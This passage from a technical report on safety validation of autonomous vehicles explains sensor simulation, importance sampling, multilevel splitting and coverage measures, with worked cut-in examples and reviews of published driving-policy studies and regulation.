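If perception causes much of the reality gap, one remedy is to generate more realistic sensor data. A common method, Gaussian splatting, reconstructs a recorded scene from many small, soft-edged blobs and renders it from new viewpoints. A closed-loop search needs those viewpoints whenever the policy leaves the recorded path. According to practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat*, the method still has trouble with reflections, physical materials and objects that change shape.

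Waymo (2026) announced a different approach in its World Model, which generates camera and lidar data with a neural network. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large collection of videos to generate interactive scenes. Engineers can change the ego vehicle's actions, the road layout, the behaviour of other road users, and the weather or time of day. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a vehicle facing the wrong way.

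Waymo says its World Model stays realistic on routes where splatting breaks down because the cameras never recorded the view. The announcement supports this with example videos but no measurements. It does not report how often a policy passes or fails the same test in the World Model and on a real road. The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues classes it as an announcement of capabilities, not independent validation.

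Researchers have measured other learned simulators more directly. For one lidar simulator cited in the review, developers compared how accurately a detector found objects in simulated and real scans. This comparison is better evidence than a visual similarity score, because a network can respond differently to two images that look alike to people. However, it does not test whether the whole car would brake in time.

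Waymo also suggests using the World Model to test whether its car could safely have kept going where it had yielded. The answer depends on how the other driver would have responded, and realistic images do not make the simulated response more accurate. A useful check would stage the same encounter on a track, with a person driving the other car, and compare the results with the generated version. The track data would have to be new to both the policy and the World Model, because a model can reproduce encounters from its training data without being able to predict new ones.

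## Estimating failure rates and judging a search that finds nothing

After confirming that a failure is real, a tester still has to estimate how often it would happen. The number of counterexamples is not enough, because it depends on which scenarios the search tested. Suppose the starting gaps in real cut-ins follow a normal distribution with a mean of 31.1 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the other car always holds its speed. The policy collides at any gap below 11.1 metres, four standard deviations below the mean, so about 3.2 in 100,000 cut-ins end in a collision. If the tester instead samples gaps uniformly between 5 and 40 metres, 17% of tests end in a collision, and in an evolutionary search, every test in the last generation could.

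*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread in tests of a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The scenario was also a cut-in, but the tests varied the error in the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position rather than the other driver's behaviour.

| Method | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
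|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling from the error model | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Sampling with a diffusion model trained on near-failures | 300 | 3.1% |

None of these percentages is the planner's failure rate, and the two lower rows depend on how the search was set up. In trial runs of adaptive stress testing, raising the adversary's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut its share of collisions from 96% to 3%, with no change to the planner.

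### Weighting each failure

Importance sampling turns the results of a biased search into an estimate of the failure rate. Let p(x) be the probability density of a disturbance in real traffic and q(x) the density from which the tester draws. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

P_fail = ∫ 1{x fails} · p(x) dx = ∫ 1{x fails} · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over draws from q, so the tester can estimate it from N runs as

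P̂ = (1/N) · Σ 1{xᵢ fails} · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Each failure has weight p/q, so if q makes a disturbance a thousand times more common than it is in real traffic, a failure under that disturbance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average provided that q is above zero for every failure where p is above zero.

In the cut-in, let z be the number of standard deviations by which the gap is shorter than average, so that the policy fails when z exceeds 4. With plain sampling, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(N·P_fail). Getting it down to 10% takes

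N = 1 / (0.0000317 × 0.1²) ≈ 3.2 million runs.

Now suppose the tester draws z from a normal distribution centred on 4, which means gaps centred on 11.1 metres. About half the runs fail, and the weight of each failure is

p(z)/q(z) = e^(−z²/2) / e^(−(z−4)²/2) = e^(8−4z).

A failure at z = 4 counts as 0.000335, and a rarer one at z = 5 as 0.000006. If Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z, the relative variance of a single run is

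e¹⁶ · Q(8) / Q(4)² − 1 ≈ 4.5.

A relative error of 10% therefore takes 4.5 / 0.1² = 450 runs, about 7,000 times fewer than plain sampling.

The best possible q would draw only failures, in proportion to p. As Corso and colleagues note in their survey, a single run would then give P_fail exactly, but constructing that q requires already knowing P_fail. So practical methods use the failures they find to approximate this q.

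### When the sampling distribution misses a type of failure

Suppose the policy has a second fault and ignores any car that merges more than 51.1 metres ahead. That is four standard deviations above the mean, so the true failure rate doubles to 6.3 in 100,000. If a tester draws gaps centred on 11.1 metres, the chance of drawing one that long is about 6 in 10¹⁶ per run. The 450 runs will again give an estimate near 3.2 in 100,000, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%.

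The estimator is still unbiased because a long-gap failure would have a weight of at least 26 billion, but in practice one is never drawn. Corso and colleagues advise testers to watch for very large weights as a sign of a poor q, but none appear here. Drawing half the gaps around each fault would solve the problem, but only for a tester who knows about both faults. Drawing a tenth of the runs from p is a sensible precaution because it limits every weight to 10, but 45 ordinary cut-ins are very unlikely to include one that is four standard deviations from the mean.

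Published methods have the same problem. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) fits a model of the region where failures lie and samples there. For an adaptive cruise control, ten times as many runs cut its error roughly tenfold, whereas the error from plain sampling falls only about threefold. In a second test, on a four-rotor drone, the fitted region missed some real failures. In the truck study, Warner and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing needed few runs but tended to repeat one pattern of failure, while the diffusion model found more varied and more likely failures.

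### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, each a little closer to failure than the last. It does not require the tester to choose q.

1. **Run.** Draw a set of scenarios from p, run them and compute the robustness of each.
2. **Set a level.** Take the median robustness as the level, so that half the runs lie below it.
3. **Copy.** Discard the safer half and replace it with copies of the more dangerous half.
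4. **Vary.** Make small random changes to each copy and rerun it. Reject any change that takes the run back above the level, and accept the others at a rate that keeps the scenarios distributed according to p.
5. **Repeat.** Set a new level and continue until the level reaches zero.

Each level halves the probability. A failure rate of 3.2 in 100,000 is close to 0.5¹⁵, so the cut-in takes about 15 levels. With 1,000 scenarios and ten changes per copy, this requires roughly 75,000 simulations. In the ideal case, the changes make the copies independent and the relative error is about 12%. Plain sampling would need about 2 million runs for the same accuracy.

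Robustness is a natural choice for the levels, and *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) computes it from requirements in signal temporal logic. But splitting can also miss failures. At a gap of 50 metres the cut-in looks very safe, with a robustness of 38.9, so the algorithm discards long gaps in its early rounds and probably never reaches the fault at 51.1 metres. In reactive traffic, a small change to a copy may also make another driver respond differently and send the run back above the level. The algorithm then rejects most changes, and the copies stay nearly identical.

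### The first large driving study

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied importance sampling to learned driving policies in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They simulated six cars on a 2-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. The policy being tested drove one car, and neural networks trained on recordings from the same road drove the other five. They tested two policies, one using mainly lidar and the other driving end to end from rendered camera images and lidar.

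Their p covered the cars' starting positions, headings and speeds, and the other drivers' behavior. They trained several versions of the traffic model and treated the 404 weights in its last layer as random, so each draw gave a slightly different kind of driver. They then used the cross-entropy method to search for a q that made dangerous runs more common. The search could shift the average of each network weight by no more than 0.01, which kept the driving reasonably human. Under the resulting q, other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster.

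The table shows their estimates for the lidar policy, with standard errors. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell to or below the threshold.

| Threshold (s) | Plain, 1.3 million runs (per 100,000) | Plain, 100,000 runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 2.0 ± 0.9 |
| 0.15 | 8.1 ± 0.8 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 6.6 ± 1.5 |
| 0.19 | 133 ± 3 | 132 ± 12 | 108 ± 10 |
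| 0.20 | 186 ± 4 | 185 ± 14 | 164 ± 14 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling, but for the lidar policy the comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs used to find q. For that policy, the importance-sampling estimate at a threshold of 0.19 seconds is about 2.5 standard errors below the best plain-sampling estimate. For the camera policy, the importance-sampling estimate was lower than the plain-sampling estimate at all four thresholds tested. This may be chance, since the four results come from the same runs and aren't independent, but it is also what one would expect if sampling from q seldom produced some kinds of failure.

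Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, ran multilevel splitting on OpenPilot, a motorway driver-assistance system from Comma AI that people were already using. They tested it in CARLA with five other cars and varying weather. About one 10-second run in 10,000 brought the time to collision below 0.1 seconds, which they convert to one such event every 1,250 miles. Many of the failures involved low sun or heavy rain. In one, the camera system's output correctly indicated uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planner did not allow enough for this and accelerated into that car.

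Splitting alone reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten compared with the same number of plain runs, but plain sampling was better for events more common than about one in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then fitted a generative model to the failures and sampled from it. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100 compared with plain sampling, whose run budget this time included the runs used in the search. The simulated car had no radar and no driver to take over, so the real system may fail less often than estimated.

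*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) presents a later method that combines splitting's exploration with information about which direction lowers the safety score. One of its test cases compares two learned navigation systems.

### Changing only the moments that matter

Importance sampling becomes unstable in long runs, because a run's weight is the product of the weights at every step. If q differs from p by 10% at each of 80 steps, the product can reach 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000, and a few runs then dominate the estimate.

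*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by leaving the simulated drivers' behavior unchanged most of the time. The drivers follow a model fitted to recorded traffic until one of them is in a position to cause a crash. A neural network then sets the probability that this driver makes a dangerous move. At every other step, q equals p, so the weight is exactly 1.

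Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning could not train such a network. Feng and colleagues therefore removed every step at which no crash was near and joined the rest. In one experiment this discarded 99.3% of the steps. They also trained the network on data from a fixed sampling policy instead of data from the network's latest version. When they used the latest version, crashes became more frequent and training appeared to go well, but the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate.

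In the basic test, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane motorway, the trained traffic caused a crash in about one in 300 runs. After weighting, the crash rate agreed with the 1.58 in 10 million that Feng and colleagues measured in 234 million plain runs. The table shows how many tests each approach needed to reach a confidence interval of plus or minus 30%.

| Test | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Ratio |
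|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the track tests, a real car running Autoware drove among virtual cars. Running 25 million plain laps was not feasible, so the track figures are calculated, and only the simulation results compare two sets of actual runs. The counts also exclude the training of the traffic, although the same trained traffic sped up testing of a second driving policy by a factor of about 1,000.

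The group's newest work applies a related method to entire urban trips. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports about 3,500 simulated laps of the Mcity track by the current version of Autoware, which took 936 hours of computing. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had set out to test. In one case, a car edging into a small roundabout at a certain position made Autoware replan its path and then stop permanently. Autoware's developers have since fixed this fault.

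A crash every 330 miles is common enough to estimate by plain sampling, which would reach a 10% error in about 33,000 simulated miles. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on a policy that rarely crashes. According to Part I of the Mcity study, the method identifies dangerous moves with a model of human driving in place of the policy under test. If a learned policy fails in situations that people handle easily, nothing in the method would make those situations more common in the search.

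### Probabilities that depend on the scene

With reactive traffic, the tester cannot assign a probability to another driver's action without knowing the scene in which it happens. Let s_k be the scene at step k and u_k the actions of the other drivers. The probability of a whole run is then

p(x) = p(s₀) · p(u₀ | s₀) · p(u₁ | s₁) · … · p(u_T | s_T).

The ego vehicle's earlier actions affect every scene after the first. The same braking sequence can therefore be ordinary behind one policy and very unusual behind another, so the tester has to recompute the weights for each policy. Sampling distributions can also depend on the scene. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021), a thesis, found that this made them more efficient, but that the number of possible scenes may limit the method.

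Suppose one driver in 1,000 brakes at 4 metres per second squared just after cutting in, whatever the gap. The policy needs a gap of 27.6 metres to avoid a collision, and 24% of gaps are shorter than that. These drivers add about 24 collisions per 100,000 cut-ins to the 3.2 from everyone else. But if the same number of drivers brake only when the car behind is more than 27.6 metres away, they add none. In that case, a model that matches the overall frequency of braking but leaves out its dependence on the gap would overestimate the collision rate more than eightfold.

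Errors in the probabilities directly affect the estimated failure rate. If one driver in 100 brakes regardless of the gap, instead of one in 1,000, the rate rises from 27 to about 245 per 100,000. Small errors at each step also compound. Overestimating the probability of a driver's action by 10% at each of 16 half-second steps makes the whole sequence look 4.6 times as likely as it is. The confidence interval doesn't include these errors, because it measures only the error from using a limited number of runs. Norden and colleagues likewise note that no search algorithm can correct for an unrealistic model of human behaviour.

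The Mcity study uses crash statistics to adjust the traffic model. Each simulated driver sometimes fails to notice one of the six nearest road users, and the researchers adjusted how often this happens until the mix of crash types was close to that in real records. Simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. This model is better than one in which drivers never crash, but the agreement is only weak evidence that it is right, because the researchers tuned it to crash data. The comparison also covers only people driving among other people, and drivers may respond differently to an automated car that stops without warning.

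### When a search finds nothing

Finding no failures in N runs does not mean that the failure rate is zero. The RAND report's formula for miles driven without a death also applies to simulated runs. After N independent runs without a failure, it gives, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on the failure rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. For Warner and colleagues' 2,000 plain runs, the limit is 0.15%. Hoeffding's inequality, the more general bound that Corso and colleagues give, would allow a rate of up to 3%.

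The bound holds only if the runs are independent and drawn from p, and runs from an adaptive search are neither. Suppose a search in the cut-in gets stuck and makes 10,000 runs at gaps between 12 and 14 metres without a failure. The formula would give a limit of 3 in 10,000, but the runs provide no information about gaps below 11.1 metres. A tester who wants a bound has to reserve some runs to be drawn independently from p and count only those. If 9,000 guided runs and 1,000 independent ones all finish without a failure, the limit is 3 in 1,000.

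Plain runs may also be less independent than they look. If a tester starts 1,000 runs from ten recorded scenes and changes only the traffic model's random seed, the sample contains just ten road layouts and starting positions.

Repeated attempts also weaken the bound. A policy with a failure rate of 3/N has a 5% chance of passing all N runs. If a developer retrains after every failure but the rate never improves, the chance that at least one of 20 submitted policies passes is 64%. The developer needs to fix the number of attempts in advance or require a stricter result from each one.

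### Measuring coverage

Without a bound, the tester can at least measure how thoroughly the search explored its space. Corso and colleagues describe two measures, dispersion and star discrepancy. Dispersion is the radius of the largest region that contains no test. If ten tests sit at the centres of ten equal slices of the range from 5 to 40 metres, no value in the range is more than 1.75 metres from a test, so the dispersion is 1.75 metres. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between the share of tests in any part of the space and that part's share of the volume. If 90 of 100 tests lie in the lower half of the range, the discrepancy is at least 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

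Both become hard to use as the number of parameters grows. Dividing each of ten parameters into ten slices gives 10 billion cells. Testers can instead measure coverage of the scenes that occur during the runs, but many scenes are impossible to reach, so even an exhaustive search may score low. One remedy is to track how much coverage each new batch of runs adds and stop when the increase falls below a set value.

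*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures the volume of the dangerous part of the scenario space, which requires no data on how often each scenario occurs. In the cut-in scenario, that volume is 17% of the range. Weighting each scenario by its probability gives the crash rate, which is 3.2 in 100,000. The volume is useful for comparing two policies when nobody trusts the scenario probabilities, but a policy with the smaller dangerous volume may still crash more often if its failures occur in common situations.

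Coverage also gives no information about what happens between the tests unless the policy behaves similarly in similar situations. In the Mcity study's competency test, the researchers explicitly assume that a policy that passes one test would also pass nearby tests, within a distance that shrinks as the tests get harder. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in tests, each run three times, and earned a certificate at the 95% confidence level. But the researchers calculated that level by setting the probability of a hidden failure near a passed test to zero. The 95% therefore depends on an assumption that Li and colleagues found doubtful for most of the eight open driving systems they tested. The other car in these cut-ins also held its speed and did not react.

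### Planted faults and stopping rules

A tester can check a search by planting faults for it to find. Even with a black-box policy, a small program between the policy and the simulator can override the policy's commands under chosen conditions, for example by cancelling all braking when a car merges between 30 and 31 metres ahead. The tester then runs the search with its usual budget and counts how many planted faults it finds. A search guided by robustness towards shorter gaps would probably miss this fault, which would show the tester that finding no faults at longer gaps is weak evidence that none exist there.

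If the search finds all of 20 planted faults, the tester can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of faults of that kind, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. This doesn't extend to different kinds of faults, and planted faults are likely to be simpler than the real weaknesses of a neural network. Missing them is therefore stronger evidence that a search is poor than finding them is that it is good. In reactive traffic, some planted faults should depend on how drivers respond to each other, such as the ego vehicle speeding up after another car has started to yield.

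When to stop a search depends on its aim. If the aim is to estimate a failure rate, the tester can stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough, as Feng and colleagues did at plus or minus 30%. If the aim is to find every type of failure, a better guide is how often new types appear. Suppose 200 failures sampled independently from real traffic conditions include six types that appeared only once. The Good–Turing formula then puts the chance that the next failure is of a new type at about 6/200, or 3%. The formula does not hold for an adaptive search, but a long stretch without new types, high coverage and success in finding planted faults together make a reasonable case for stopping. The tester should choose the thresholds before the search starts, because it is otherwise easy to stop at a convenient moment.

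### Failures outside the searched space

All these measures apply only to the space the tester defined. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a closed-loop benchmark built on CARLA, shows how much can lie outside that space. It has 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other changes that scenario in a way that is new to the policies. According to *BLUE* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a driving model, the road, starting points, traffic and destination stay the same within each pair, so a difference in results comes from the change alone.

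The 17 scenario types include irrelevant visual changes, unfamiliar-looking obstacles, animals crossing and a completely blocked road. Futurism reports that success rates fell by 22.8% on average. With a fall of that size, a policy that completed 80 of the 100 familiar routes would complete about 62 of the altered ones. In the published videos, one car drives into an elephant and another hits a parked fire engine at full speed. Andreas Geiger of the University of Tübingen, one of the benchmark's creators, says that strong results on existing benchmarks may be "just strong memorization", because developers train and test their models on the same scenarios.

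A search over gaps, speeds and braking could not have found these failures, because no setting of those parameters puts a fire engine in the road. The tester could add a fire engine to the search space and search again, but would have to think of it first. People also thought up the situations in Fail2Drive, and the fall in success does not show how often a real car would meet them. Parked fire engines are common, for example, while an elephant in the road matters little to most road users.

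### Sifakis's objection and the statistical reply

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on verification, argues that this problem undermines claims based on simulated mileage. In an interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Xiao, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*), he calls an American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident technically meaningless. He says the company would have to state how simulated miles relate to real ones and specify the weather, roads and vehicles. More fundamentally, engineers need a theory of coverage to establish that the tests include every kind of dangerous situation. Such theories exist for conventional software but not for automated vehicles.

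Sifakis estimates that driving involves about 15 kinds of manoeuvre. Engineers can check each one separately, but they must also check combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres make 225 ordered pairs and 3,375 sequences of three. Li and colleagues, including Sifakis, conclude in their 2025 paper that strong guarantees are impossible with current systems. They recommend designing driving systems so that passing one test implies passing others. Sifakis also advises the ride-hailing company Caocao Mobility, which is developing robotaxis and plans to check them one driving task at a time.

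Estimating a failure rate does not require complete coverage. A large enough random sample gives a reliable average even if many kinds of situation never appear in it, because those situations must be rare. O'Kelly and colleagues add that nobody can fully specify correct driving, since any policy can crash because of someone else. They therefore consider the probability of a crash a more practical measure than a proof of correctness.

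This reply works well for road miles because real traffic supplies situations in their true proportions, which is why Waymo's record counts as evidence although no coverage theory supports it. For simulated miles, the reply works only if p is right. By the 3/N rule, 10 billion simulated miles without a death would put the rate below 0.3 per billion miles, about 36 times lower than the US rate in 2013, but only for the simulator's traffic. If the simulator contains no parked fire engines, or its drivers always give way, another 10 billion miles would not reveal the problem. Sifakis's criticism of simulated mileage is therefore sound, but evidence that the simulator predicts real failure rates would help answer it, as would a coverage theory.

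Averages from real roads have a different limitation, which is that crash statistics leave out incidents such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus. An opinion article in Streetsblog makes this point, while accepting that Waymo's cars have far fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency services.

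### Where regulation stands

Sifakis also contrasts regulation in the United States and China. In the United States, manufacturers usually publish their own figures for road and simulated miles, with no clear rule for how these figures demonstrate safety. China is writing rules and testing whether vehicles comply, which Sifakis thinks may slow development but will be an advantage in the long run. China published its mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first US federal performance standards for automated vehicles.

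UN Regulation 157 takes a competent and careful human driver as its general standard. A tester can use that standard to judge one simulated cut-in at a time. To turn these judgments into a failure rate, the tester would have to weight each one by how often the situation occurs, which again requires a realistic model of how other drivers respond.
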